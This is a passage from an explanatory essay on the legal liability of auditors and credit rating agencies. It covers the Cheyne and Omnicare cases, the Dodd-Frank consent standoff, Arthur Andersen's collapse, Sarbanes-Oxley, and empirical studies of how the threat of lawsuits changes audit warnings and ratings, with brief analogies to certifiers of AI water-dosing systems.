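The Cheyne investors still had to prove fraud after the agencies lost their First Amendment defence. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (Scheindlin, 2012), the judge called ratings "fact-based opinions". An agency that issues a rating implies that it has analysed data and reached a conclusion, so the rating is more than a guess, but no objective test can show that it is correct. She therefore held that to prove fraud, the investors had to show both that the rating was false or misleading and that the agency did not believe it, neither of which Cheyne's later collapse could prove.

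The investors had found candid evidence in the agencies' files. Moody's lead analyst on Cheyne had written that there was "no actual data backing the current model assumptions". He admitted that he did not know the US mortgage-bond market in detail, although Cheyne could put up to half its money into bonds backed by home equity loans. His counterpart at S&P had struggled to explain the agency's figures because "there is no science behind it". An S&P analyst told a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", though it is unclear which deal she meant. S&P's former head of ratings for a related type of security said in a television interview that the agency had not turned down deals when it lacked data because the "revenue potential was too large".

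Members of the rating committees testified that they had honestly believed in the ratings, and Moody's dismissed the messages as "water-cooler gossip". Scheindlin decided only that a jury could reasonably side with the investors. No jury decided the case, because the agencies and Morgan Stanley settled in April 2013, two weeks before trial, according to Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm.

Proving disbelief would be much harder against an agency whose staff wrote fewer emails or never considered whether the model was sound. The investors also had a negligence claim, which did not depend on what the analysts believed. Scheindlin allowed it to proceed in May 2012, reasoning that an agency could owe a duty to a select group of qualified investors. In their *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012), the agencies objected that this group contained thousands of institutions and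 kept changing, and that recent New York rulings had found no such duty. She refused to reconsider. But that August a federal appeals court rejected another investor's negligence claim against rating agencies under New York law because the investor had not alleged any direct contact with them. This requirement is the near-privity rule from *Credit Alliance*, and it can defeat negligence claims over careless ratings even where the First Amendment offers no defense.

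### When a sincere opinion misleads

Investors do not have to prove fraud under section 11, the strict US rule on errors in securities filings. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how section 11 applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had stated when selling shares that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, but they did not dispute that Omnicare had believed what it wrote.

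The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market. If she means it, she has told the truth about her belief, even if a competitor has just launched a sharper television. She would be liable if she knew that her company's picture was only the second sharpest. She could also be liable if she said the picture was the sharpest because the televisions used a patented technology, when they did not.

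An opinion can also mislead by omission. Investors may reasonably assume that a company has some basis for its opinion, and the company can be liable if it has not done the work they would expect and does not say so. Kagan's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But the company need not mention every fact against its opinion, and a court has to read the opinion together with any warnings around it. Omnicare had warned that regulators might interpret the law differently. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had left out anything that made its opinions misleading.

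If the water certifier had written, "In our opinion, the system can run safely with less human oversight", and believed it, its customers might still reasonably have assumed that it had tested what happens when a sensor fails. On *Omnicare*'s reasoning, the certifier would have misled them by not mentioning that it had skipped those tests. An honest description of the narrower tests would probably have protected the certifier, as under *Ultramares*, but it would also have shown the waterworks that it should keep its operators. *Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so a court would not have to apply it to a safety certificate. But the court in *Hanberry* had already rejected a magazine's claim that its seal of approval was only an opinion, and the case for liability is at least as strong when a certified system has poisoned someone.

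### The agencies refuse to be experts

Rating agencies had long avoided the liability that auditors face as experts under section 11, because the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted recognised agencies. A company could print its AAA rating in the filing without making the agency liable for it.

Congress abolished this exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The law firm Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that from 22 July 2010, a company needed a rating agency's consent to include its rating, and an agency that consented accepted liability as an expert. The agencies refused to consent. American Banker's *Ford Motor Credit in $1B Bond Sale* reported that they objected to taking on an unknown amount of additional liability, and that they had previously described their ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment.

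This caused an immediate problem for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. Another SEC rule required sellers of these bonds to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. The agencies would not let them do so, and the public market froze. Ford's lending arm had to halt a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans after S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a fourth agency, DBRS, withdrew permission to publish their ratings, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

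The SEC gave way on the day the exemption ended. In *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, Cross (2010), who ran the SEC division that reviews these filings, announced that companies could leave ratings out of them for six months. The division did this through a no-action letter, in which staff promise not to recommend enforcement. Ford's sale went ahead. In November the staff extended the relief indefinitely, and an industry group welcomed the decision, saying the whole public market would otherwise have closed in late January, according to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*.

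Massachusetts' attorney general, Martha Coakley, objected that the SEC had other choices, such as recognising new rating agencies that were willing to accept liability (Hamilton, 2011). In a letter to the SEC, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office pointed out that a promise not to enforce a rule does not change whether someone is breaking it. The relief was still in place in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw it.

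The rating agencies won because the SEC let companies sell bonds without naming their ratings in the filing. Auditors cannot refuse consent so easily, because the law requires audited accounts in most public offerings and an auditor that refuses loses the work. They therefore accept section 11 liability as part of doing business. One rating agency might eventually have consented for the same reason, but the SEC ended the standoff within a day, so this was never tested.

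Investors had also tried to sue the agencies under section 11 as underwriters, the firms that bring securities to market, because the agencies had helped design the securities. A federal appeals court rejected that attempt in 2011. It reasoned that a rating was the agency's opinion of a security's creditworthiness and therefore fell under the rules for experts. Those rules apply only to experts who consent, and the agencies had not consented.

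Other parts of Dodd-Frank survived. According to Langenbucher, they gave the SEC more power to supervise rating agencies, tightened the rules on conflicts of interest, and required agencies to disclose how well their ratings had performed. They also made it easier for investors to begin a fraud claim, which they can now do by setting out facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly or to verify the facts with an independent source. Langenbucher notes that this change has had limited effect. Researchers have also measured whether the Act made ratings more accurate.

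### What the agencies paid

Government lawsuits cost the rating agencies far more than most private ones. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, accusing it of inflating ratings to win business while telling investors that the ratings were independent and objective. S&P argued that those assurances were puffery, meaning sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge let the case continue. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and it settled with CalPERS for another $125 million. Moody's paid CalPERS $130 million in 2016, and in January 2017 agreed to pay almost $864 million to the Department of Justice, 21 states and the District.

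These sums are large even compared with what the agencies had earned. S&P's annual income from structured finance, which included mortgage securities, tripled between 2002 and 2007 to $561 million, according to US Senate investigators quoted by Scheindlin. Its settlement with the governments equaled about two and a half years of that peak income. But the settlement came eight years after the peak, when many of the people who had approved the ratings had presumably collected their bonuses and moved on. The governments also had powers that investors lack, so the settlements are weak evidence of what an ordinary claimant could recover.

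### Australia and the European Union

Australian courts also treat a rating as an opinion, but have drawn the opposite conclusion. In *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), local councils in New South Wales had bought complex notes designed by the bank ABN AMRO and rated AAA by S&P, and lost most of their money within about two years. S&P had accepted the bank's incorrect figure for one of the most important inputs to its model instead of calculating its own.

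The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court upheld a ruling that S&P was liable to the councils, although they had no contract with it. An AAA rating implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it, and neither was true. S&P's disclaimers did not protect it. The court was not worried about unlimited liability, because S&P knew that investors in these notes would rely on its rating, and they could not lose more than the notes were worth. Unlike the Cheyne investors in their fraud claim, the councils did not have to prove that anyone at S&P had doubted the rating.

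The European Union chose a standard between negligence and fraud. Article 35a of its regulation on rating agencies, added in 2013, lets investors and issuers claim damages from an agency that broke certain rules in the regulation intentionally or through gross negligence, if this affected a rating. An investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating. National courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so an agency's liability for the same mistake can vary by country, as a notified body's can. An investor does not have to prove that the agency disbelieved its rating, but must identify a rule the agency broke, and most of the evidence for that will be in the agency's own files.

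## What did the collapse of Arthur Andersen show?

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world, with about 28,000 partners and employees in the United States. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstruction of justice in connection with its work for the energy company Enron, and by September it had stopped auditing listed companies. No large auditor has suffered a heavier penalty, but the case is weaker evidence than it seems about whether severe punishment can discipline a gatekeeper. The conviction was not for a careless or dishonest audit, and the firm had already survived several penalties for bad audits.

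### Penalties that changed little

Andersen had audited the rubbish-collection company Waste Management since before it went public in 1971. According to the SEC's (2001) account of its settlement with the firm, Andersen's staff identified $128 million of misstatements in the 1993 audit, enough to reduce the year's profit by 12%. The partners consulted their superiors, decided that the errors were not material, and approved the accounts. They also gave the company a list of accounting changes that it had to make. Waste Management agreed to the list but then ignored much of it, and Andersen kept approving the accounts. In 1996 Andersen staff complained in an internal memorandum that the company had "used other gains to bury charges", but the firm still did not withdraw its opinion. Two years later Waste Management admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax profits by $1.43 billion.

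Andersen already knew about the problem, so more careful testing would not have helped. It also had a reason to tolerate the problem. Between 1991 and 1997, it billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits, while Andersen and a related consulting firm billed almost $18 million for other work. The partner in charge of the audit also ran marketing for Andersen's Chicago office, and Andersen considered these billings when it set his pay.

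In June 2001 Andersen paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and accepted a court order not to break the securities laws again. The penalty was smaller than the audit fees. Three partners paid $30,000 to $50,000 each and lost the right to practise before the SEC for at least three or five years. A fourth received a one-year suspension. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) reports that Andersen had by then promoted this partner to a senior post in risk management, where he wrote its policy on keeping and destroying documents.

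The SEC later estimated that shareholders lost more than $6 billion from the fraud (Toppo, *Garbage company sued in fraud case*). Andersen and Waste Management together paid $220 million to settle one set of claims, and Andersen paid Waste Management another $20 million (Jackson, 2001, *Waste Management Settles Lawsuits*).

Andersen had faced criminal charges before. In 1996 it paid $10.3 million over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company that collapsed in a fraud. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the firm, partly to protect innocent employees, and did not require it to admit wrongdoing. Brickey notes that Andersen had destroyed documents in that case too. It later paid $90 million to Colonial Realty's investors and $110 million to shareholders of Sunbeam, an appliance maker. Investors in the Baptist Foundation of Arizona, a charity that ran a Ponzi scheme, lost about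 $570 million, and Andersen agreed in 2002 to pay them $217 million.

These were large sums, but Andersen could pay them out of the income from its other clients. The Waste Management case was the SEC's first fraud complaint against a major accounting firm in decades, yet Andersen still audited about 2,300 listed companies at the end of that year.

### Enron

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The $52 million total made Enron Andersen's largest client, but it was only about 1.3% of the firm's American revenue of $4 billion. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron had become too risky. They decided to keep it as a client and estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015).

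Andersen was risking about $76 of other income for every dollar it earned from Enron, so approving Enron's accounts was a poor bet by the usual reasoning about reputation. The decision makes more sense for the people who ran the account. David Duncan, the partner in charge, went on holiday with Enron executives. More than 85 Andersen accountants had left to work for Enron since 1989, and some of them now dealt with their former colleagues. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, questioned Enron's accounting, Andersen stopped consulting him at the request of Enron's managers.

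On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day. Andersen's document policy required staff to keep only what supported their work, but barred them from destroying anything related to threatened litigation. Hasnas, in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, describes how Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, repeatedly pointed colleagues to this policy that month. From 23 October, Andersen's Enron team shredded tons of paper and deleted computer files. It stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

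Andersen disclosed the shredding on 10 January 2002. The Justice Department offered to negotiate but insisted that the firm admit wrongdoing. Andersen would admit only that some of its employees had done wrong, and the talks failed. On 14 March prosecutors announced that they had charged the firm with obstructing justice. Andersen argued that the whole firm should not be punished for what a few people in Houston had done. Under US federal law, however, a firm is responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, and the Houston office was not a separate legal entity that prosecutors could have charged instead.

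Destroying documents in these circumstances was not yet a crime, so prosecutors relied on a law against "corruptly" persuading someone else to do so. The jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. Hasnas concludes that the verdict apparently rested on Temple's advice to Duncan about a memorandum on an Enron press release, rather than on the shredding. Temple had advised him to remove words that might suggest Andersen had found the release misleading. The court fined Andersen $500,000.

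Andersen stopped auditing listed companies on 31 August, when it had fewer than 3,000 people left in the United States. About 200 remained in May 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The court held that the trial judge should have told jurors they could convict only if Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong and had a particular official proceeding in mind. Chief Justice Rehnquist found it "striking how little culpability the instructions required" (Greenhouse, *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*). The court did not find Andersen innocent, but prosecutors had little reason to retry a firm with no business left.

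### Why clients left

Clients may have left Andersen because they no longer trusted it, because they expected lawsuits to bankrupt it, or because a conviction would stop it from auditing them. The timing of their departures offers some evidence of which reason mattered. A few large clients, including Merck, FedEx and Delta Air Lines, left before prosecutors announced the charge. By 2 April Andersen had lost just over 100 listed clients that year, most of them in the previous month, according to the Associated Press' *More companies back away from auditing firm* (2002). By the time of the conviction it had lost 722, almost a third of the total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture* (2002).

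Most of the losses therefore came after the charge, which gave even clients that trusted Andersen a reason to leave. Listed companies must file accounts audited by a firm that the SEC accepts. SEC rules barred a firm convicted of a serious crime from auditing listed companies without special permission, which the SEC would not promise to give. States could also have revoked Andersen's licences. A client that waited for the verdict risked having to find a new auditor mid-year, when many other companies were looking for one too. The energy company Mirant said on 25 March that it would keep Andersen, but switched to KPMG during the trial.

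Brickey argues that Andersen's own failings, rather than the charge, destroyed the firm. She points out that Andersen already expected to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue even without a charge. Its chief executive had warned in September 2001, before the shredding began, that bad audits and lawsuits were endangering the firm. Morrison (2004), who began her career at Andersen, argues instead that the government rushed to judgement.

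Andersen might well have shrunk without the criminal charge, but a firm that loses a quarter of its revenue can cut staff and carry on. An audit firm is less likely to survive if its clients think it may lose the right to audit them. The main effect of the civil claims was probably to prevent a rescue. Deloitte and Ernst & Young had both discussed merging with Andersen, but withdrew in March because they feared taking on its liabilities.

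The collapse also left less money for Enron's investors. A magazine article in the record of the Senate Commerce Committee's *An Overview of the Enron Collapse* (2001) put the fall in the value of Enron's shares at $67 billion. Andersen's American firm eventually paid shareholders $72.5 million, about 0.1 per cent of that. A court would have awarded less than $67 billion, because part of the lost value came from false accounts that had inflated the share price. By comparison, though, the Baptist Foundation's investors recovered more than a third of their losses from Andersen. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion in all, almost entirely from banks that had helped Enron arrange its deals.

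### What happened to other clients' share prices

If investors value an auditor's reputation, news that damages it should make them trust all its clients' accounts less, and those clients' shares should fall. Researchers have looked for this effect with event studies, which compare the change in a share's price around the time of a piece of news with the change expected from the market's overall movement.

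Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied the three days beginning on 10 January 2002, when Andersen admitted the shredding. Shares in its other clients fell by more than market movements would predict. The 284 clients studied lost an average of about $37 million each, or more than $10 billion in total. Shares in clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell further than the rest. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits. They could not show that shares fell further in clients that had paid Andersen more for non-audit work, as one might expect if investors had begun to doubt its independence.

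Oil prices also fell sharply during those three days, and Andersen audited many energy companies, especially from its Houston office. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, found that the oil price and differences in industry mix explained why the shares of Andersen's clients did worse than those of other large auditors' clients, and why its Houston clients did worse than its other clients. They also examined two other events in the Enron affair and found little sign that a loss of reputation had moved share prices.

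Their explanation fits the Houston result at least as well as Chaney and Philipich's does, and it does not assume that investors suddenly changed their minds about hundreds of audits. It also fits what happened after Waste Management, when clients did not leave Andersen over evidence that it had knowingly approved false accounts.

*Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) found that the shares of Andersen's clients fell around 14 March, when the indictment was announced, and fell further where the fees they paid made Andersen look less independent. This suggests that investors had some concern about the quality of its audits. But the indictment also meant that clients might have to pay for a new auditor at short notice, which would lower their value even if Andersen's work had been perfect.

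Even a clear fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients would not prove that damage to its reputation was the cause. Investors who buy shares in an audited company also gain a possible claim against its auditor if the accounts prove false, and that claim loses its value if the auditor is about to collapse. When Laventhol & Horwath, an earlier American audit firm, went bankrupt, its clients' shares also fell, and researchers found evidence for both explanations.

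The event studies therefore provide little evidence that the market punished Andersen for poor auditing. They cannot rule it out, because investors may have gradually come to trust Andersen's audits less over the months when Enron, the shredding and the earlier scandals were in the news. A study covering only a few days would miss such a slow change.

### A penalty too costly to repeat

Andersen's collapse frightened the surviving firms. Greenhouse reported in 2005 that auditors had become more willing to stand up to clients. She quoted Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant at the SEC, who said the large firms had resisted every meaningful reform and that only a catastrophe could have overcome their opposition. He felt for Andersen's staff but thought investors had probably benefited.

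The punishment was badly aimed, though. Most of Andersen's 28,000 people had never worked on Enron's accounts or destroyed any of its documents. Many found jobs with competitors. Ernst & Young agreed to hire about 200 partners and at least 1,000 other staff, and Deloitte took 2,000 people from the tax practice. But partners, including those in cities far from Houston, lost the money they had invested in the firm. Duncan, who had organised the shredding, pleaded guilty and testified against Andersen, then withdrew his plea after the Supreme Court's ruling.

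The court fined Arthur Andersen $500,000, but clients had already punished the firm much more severely by leaving before the trial was over. No court decided how severe that punishment should be. Although a fine can be repaid if a conviction is overturned, the Supreme Court's reversal could not restore the firm.

Andersen's competitors also gained from its collapse. Of the 722 clients that had left by mid-June, 609 moved to one of the other four large firms and only 55 to a smaller one. The GAO, which investigates public spending and programmes for Congress, reported in 2003 that these four firms' clients made 99% of all sales by listed American companies. A large multinational had few real alternatives to the four, and might not be able to hire all of them, because an auditor cannot be independent of a company whose accounting systems it has designed.

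The government soon had to decide whether to risk losing another major accounting firm. KPMG had sold tax shelters that created at least $11 billion in false losses, which let wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax. In August 2005, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling in Andersen's case, KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. It also accepted limits on its tax work and supervision by an outside monitor. In return, prosecutors deferred prosecution of the criminal charge they had filed and promised to drop it if the firm kept to the agreement. They dropped it in January 2007.

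Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. It probably also mattered that KPMG gave prosecutors the admission that Andersen had refused to make. The $456 million KPMG agreed to pay was 65 times what Andersen had paid the SEC over Waste Management. KPMG had good reason to accept, since a criminal charge had recently destroyed Andersen.

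Prosecutors can get a lot from an audit firm by threatening to charge it, but only if the firm believes they might. The threat is harder to believe when everyone knows that losing one more large firm would leave only three. A firm in this position may reasonably expect a fine instead, which it can treat as a business expense if the misconduct is profitable enough.

Charging individuals avoids this problem, and prosecutors did charge former KPMG partners and employees. In 2007, however, a federal judge dismissed the charges against thirteen of them because the government had pressured KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. KPMG had given in because it feared indictment, so the threat to the firm weakened the case against the individuals accused over the shelters.

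A shortage of certifiers could produce the same difficulty in the water case. If only three firms could test AI dosing systems and every waterworks needed a certificate, closing one firm would delay approvals across the country and leave its customers with certificates they might no longer trust. The officials responsible for water supplies would have strong reasons to argue for a fine instead of closure. A larger number of competent certifiers would make the threat of closure more believable.

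### What Congress did instead

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, six weeks after Andersen's conviction and shortly after another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted to a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* recounts that congressional investigators had criticised the audit profession for governing itself poorly. The Act transferred much of the job of overseeing auditors from the profession to a new public supervisor, the PCAOB.

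Any firm that audits American listed companies must register with the PCAOB. The PCAOB inspects samples of a firm's work every year if the firm has more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. An inspector can criticise a careless audit while the client is still in business, whereas a lawsuit usually begins after investors have lost their money. The inspector also does not have to show that the auditor owed anyone a duty of care or that a particular investor relied on the audit report.

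Several of the Act's rules on independence address what went wrong at Waste Management and Enron. Auditors may no longer design an audit client's accounting systems, carry out its internal audits or sell it various other services. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor and sets its pay. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief financial officer, or takes a similar post, without waiting at least a year, the company must change auditors.

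These rules would have constrained Andersen much more at Enron, but they left some of the old incentives in place. Auditors can still sell tax advice to audit clients if the committee approves it, and the company being audited still pays for the audit. The directors on the committee may want a strict audit more than the managers do, but they too may prefer not to hear that last year's accounts were wrong.

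Congress was stricter about destroying evidence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to destroy documents in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. Hasnas points out that this made the Supreme Court's ruling in Andersen's favour largely irrelevant to later cases. Auditors must also keep their working papers for years so that inspectors and courts can see what they checked.

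The law on private lawsuits changed much less. Investors could now bring fraud claims within two years of discovering the fraud instead of one, and within five years of the fraud itself instead of three. But Congress kept the scienter requirement, the bar on investors suing auditors for aiding someone else's fraud, and proportionate liability for reckless auditors. So an investor who lost money because of a merely careless audit was in almost the same legal position after Enron as before.

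Langenbucher observes that auditors are the model for scholars who want to keep negligence as the standard for gatekeepers and reinforce it with public supervision. Sarbanes-Oxley follows that approach, but it relies far more on the supervisor than on the courts. Stricter inspections can improve future audits, but they did not replace the money that Andersen could not pay Enron's shareholders.

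## Does the threat of liability make auditors more accurate?

After Enron, Congress relied more on inspections than on lawsuits, and whether that was wise depends partly on how much the fear of being sued improves an audit. Researchers have mostly studied this by looking at how auditors and rating agencies respond when the law makes them easier or harder to sue. The evidence suggests that they give fewer warnings about troubled companies when the threat weakens and more when it grows. There is much less evidence that a stronger threat makes them right more often.

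### Signs of a bad audit

Outsiders can rarely tell how careful an audit was, so researchers rely on indirect signs. One is a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. A restatement shows that the auditor approved wrong figures, though not that it was careless, and undiscovered errors never lead to one. Another sign is the going-concern warning, which an auditor adds to its report when it seriously doubts that the client will survive the next year. Researchers can compare these warnings with what happened later, and have repeatedly found that auditors gave one before only about half of bankruptcies. But some companies fail because of events no auditor could have foreseen, and others survive after a reasonable warning.

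Signs of audit quality can also conflict. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) collects several for American companies. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence in an average of 22% of the audits they examined from 2005 to 2010, and 28.5% from 2011 to mid-2016, which suggests that audits were getting worse. But severe restatements, those that cut a company's reported profit by at least 10%, fell from about 78 a year to 43 between the same periods, which suggests that audits were getting better. The inspectors do not choose audits at random, so they may have examined more of the weak ones in the later period.

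Changes in the law are also hard to learn from. If Congress makes all auditors harder to sue at once, and they then behave differently, the cause could be the new law or something else that happened around that time. The best studies compare auditors whose liability changed with others whose liability stayed the same.

### How much auditors have to fear

Honigsberg and colleagues also measured how strong the threat of a lawsuit is. They found 504 class actions in which shareholders sued an auditor in US federal courts between January 1996 and June 2016. They also looked at 793 severe restatements, in which companies corrected serious accounting errors. Shareholders sued the auditor within a year of only about 2% of them, and sued the company's managers after 10%.

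Auditors paid an average of $8.4 million per case where the researchers could find the amount, including cases in which they paid nothing. Multiplying this by the 2% chance of a suit gives an expected cost of roughly $170,000 for approving accounts that contain a severe error. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases, and some investors sue later or in state courts. Payments also varied widely. Auditors paid nothing in just over half of the cases with known amounts, but Ernst & Young paid $335 million over its audits of Cendant, a travel and property group.

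Between 2002 and 2015, auditors paid about $1.9 billion to settle these class actions, or around 1% of the $179 billion they earned in audit fees. In 2008, the Center for Audit Quality put the cost of lawsuits far higher, at roughly 15% of audit firms' revenue. The estimates differ partly because Honigsberg and colleagues left out legal fees, claims in state courts and settlements whose size they could not find. But the industry also had a reason to stress the cost, because a US Treasury committee was then considering whether to limit auditors' liability.

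The threat of liability also weakened over time. Auditors paid to settle 77% of the cases that shareholders filed from 1996 to 1998, but only 38% of those from 2011 to 2013. The Supreme Court's 2011 ruling in *Janus* seems to explain part of the drop. It held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. Before the ruling, federal courts in California, Virginia and a dozen other states had let investors sue an auditor that was deeply involved in its client's false statements, while courts in many other states usually had not.

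Honigsberg and colleagues looked at fewer than sixty cases that investors had filed before *Janus*, some of which ended before the ruling and some after. After the ruling, courts in the fourteen states where the law had been more generous to investors became more likely to dismiss fraud claims against auditors, compared with courts elsewhere, and auditors' settlements fell. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few cases, but the result suggests that judges can change what auditors pay by changing a legal rule. It doesn't show whether auditors then do worse work.

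### Fewer warnings after 1995

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made investors' suits against auditors harder to win, which gave researchers an earlier chance to test whether the threat of liability makes auditors more accurate. According to *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002), the SEC asserted in 2000 that auditors' litigation risk had changed significantly since 1994 and that a weaker threat could influence their behaviour.

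The same two researchers had already found some support for this concern in the audit reports of 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After controlling for each company's size and financial distress, they found that auditors were less likely to have given a going-concern warning after the Act than before it. In an article for the Journal of Accountancy (2001), they pointed out that missing more bankruptcies could bring scrutiny from the public and Congress, but false alarms could harm an auditor's reputation.

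The auditors may have missed more failures because they had become careless, or because they had decided to warn only when they were surer of trouble. In the second case, they would also have given fewer false alarms to companies that survived. Every company in this sample went bankrupt, so it contains no false alarms and cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

Studies of the 1995 Act also lack a comparison group of unaffected auditors, as Lennox and Li (2012) point out in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*. They add that all the major American audit firms had become limited liability partnerships in 1994, which makes it virtually impossible to separate the effects of the two changes.

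### When partners' own savings are safer

Lennox and Li could study that second change on its own in the United Kingdom, which first let audit firms become limited liability partnerships in 2001. Suppose an audit firm has $50 million and a court orders it to pay $150 million. In an ordinary partnership, every partner can lose their house and savings to cover the remaining $100 million, even if they had nothing to do with the audit. In a limited liability partnership, the firm still loses its $50 million, but only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk.

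This change could raise or lower the quality of audits. Partners have less reason to check each other's work once they can no longer lose their homes over a colleague's mistake. But each partner also has more reason to be careful, because a partner who does good work can now be sure of keeping their savings.

Lennox and Li used data on 392,987 audits between 1999 and 2008 to test whether 38 British audit firms that became limited liability partnerships changed more than 57 that did not. They found no significant change in how often auditors qualified their approval or added a warning to it. They also found no significant change in clients' abnormal accruals, the part of the gap between earnings and cash flow that the client's business does not explain. Clients did not leave or demand lower fees, and their share prices did not react.

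The firms that switched did take on riskier work. After the switch, the share of their fees that came from publicly traded clients rose by nearly three percentage points relative to firms that did not switch. Auditors of publicly traded companies are more likely to be sued because investors rely on those companies' accounts. Auditors may therefore respond to liability partly by choosing different clients, which would not show up in a measure of how well they audit each one.

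This is a stronger design than a simple comparison before and after a law, but it tests a fairly mild change, because a careless partner could still lose everything, and so could the firm. The firms also chose whether to switch, and those that did may have been confident that their work would not suffer. Lennox and Li contrast their findings with a study of Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004, in which partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely than audit companies with limited liability to qualify their approval or add a warning. The results may differ because a company protects even a negligent auditor's personal wealth. Liability may also have mattered more in China because auditors were less closely supervised there.

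### Different rules in different states

American states differ on which third parties can sue a careless auditor, so researchers can compare auditors working under different rules in the same country. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) reports that auditors were more likely to give going-concern warnings to financially distressed clients from states with stronger liability. The comparison covered the rules on who can sue and on how defendants share the damages.

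The result fits what Geiger and Raghunandan found after 1995, and it does not depend on comparing different years. But states differ in many ways besides their liability rules, so the comparison alone does not prove that those rules caused the difference. More warnings could also mean either that auditors looked harder for trouble or that they warned more readily about the same trouble.

Insurers' reserves offer another way to compare states. An insurer has to estimate how much it will eventually pay on claims and set that amount aside. If the reserve is too small, the company looks healthier than it is. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, expected auditors to insist on more cautious accounts where third parties could sue them more easily. They tested this on 3,107 reserves that private insurers reported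 between 1993 and 2004, and concluded that state liability rules do affect auditors' behaviour. But a more cautious reserve is not always more accurate. An excessive reserve makes the insurer look weaker than it is, although anyone misled by it is unlikely to sue the auditor.

### Warnings as self-protection

Investors sue rating agencies over ratings that were too high, and hardly ever over ratings that were too low. A stronger threat of liability could therefore lead an agency to study each company more carefully, or simply to lower its ratings. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang examined which happened after July 2010, when the Act made it easier for investors to begin fraud claims against the agencies and for the SEC to punish them.

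Dimitrov and colleagues examined 26,625 decisions by Moody's, S&P and Fitch to issue, change or reaffirm ratings on American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. After adjusting for differences in companies' finances, they found that ratings were lower under the new law. The odds that a bond would be rated below investment grade, the level that many institutions require, were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a false warning, meaning a rating below investment grade on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, an increase of about 14 percentage points in the probability for a typical bond.

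These figures depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. The actual share of false warnings fell from 45% before the Act to 39% after it, because companies' finances improved as the economy recovered. The researchers argue that it should have fallen further. Their definition of a false warning is also harsh, since a rating just below investment grade is not a prediction of default within twelve months. They got similar results with a two-year limit and a lower rating threshold. But so few bonds default that almost any lower rating will count as a false warning, so the findings of lower ratings and more false warnings are nearly the same.

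Investors' reactions are better evidence that the agencies were protecting themselves. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act, but only 0.65% after it, and the fall in the company's share price halved. If the agencies had been investigating companies more thoroughly, investors should have learned more from a downgrade than before. The bond market's reaction to upgrades did not change.

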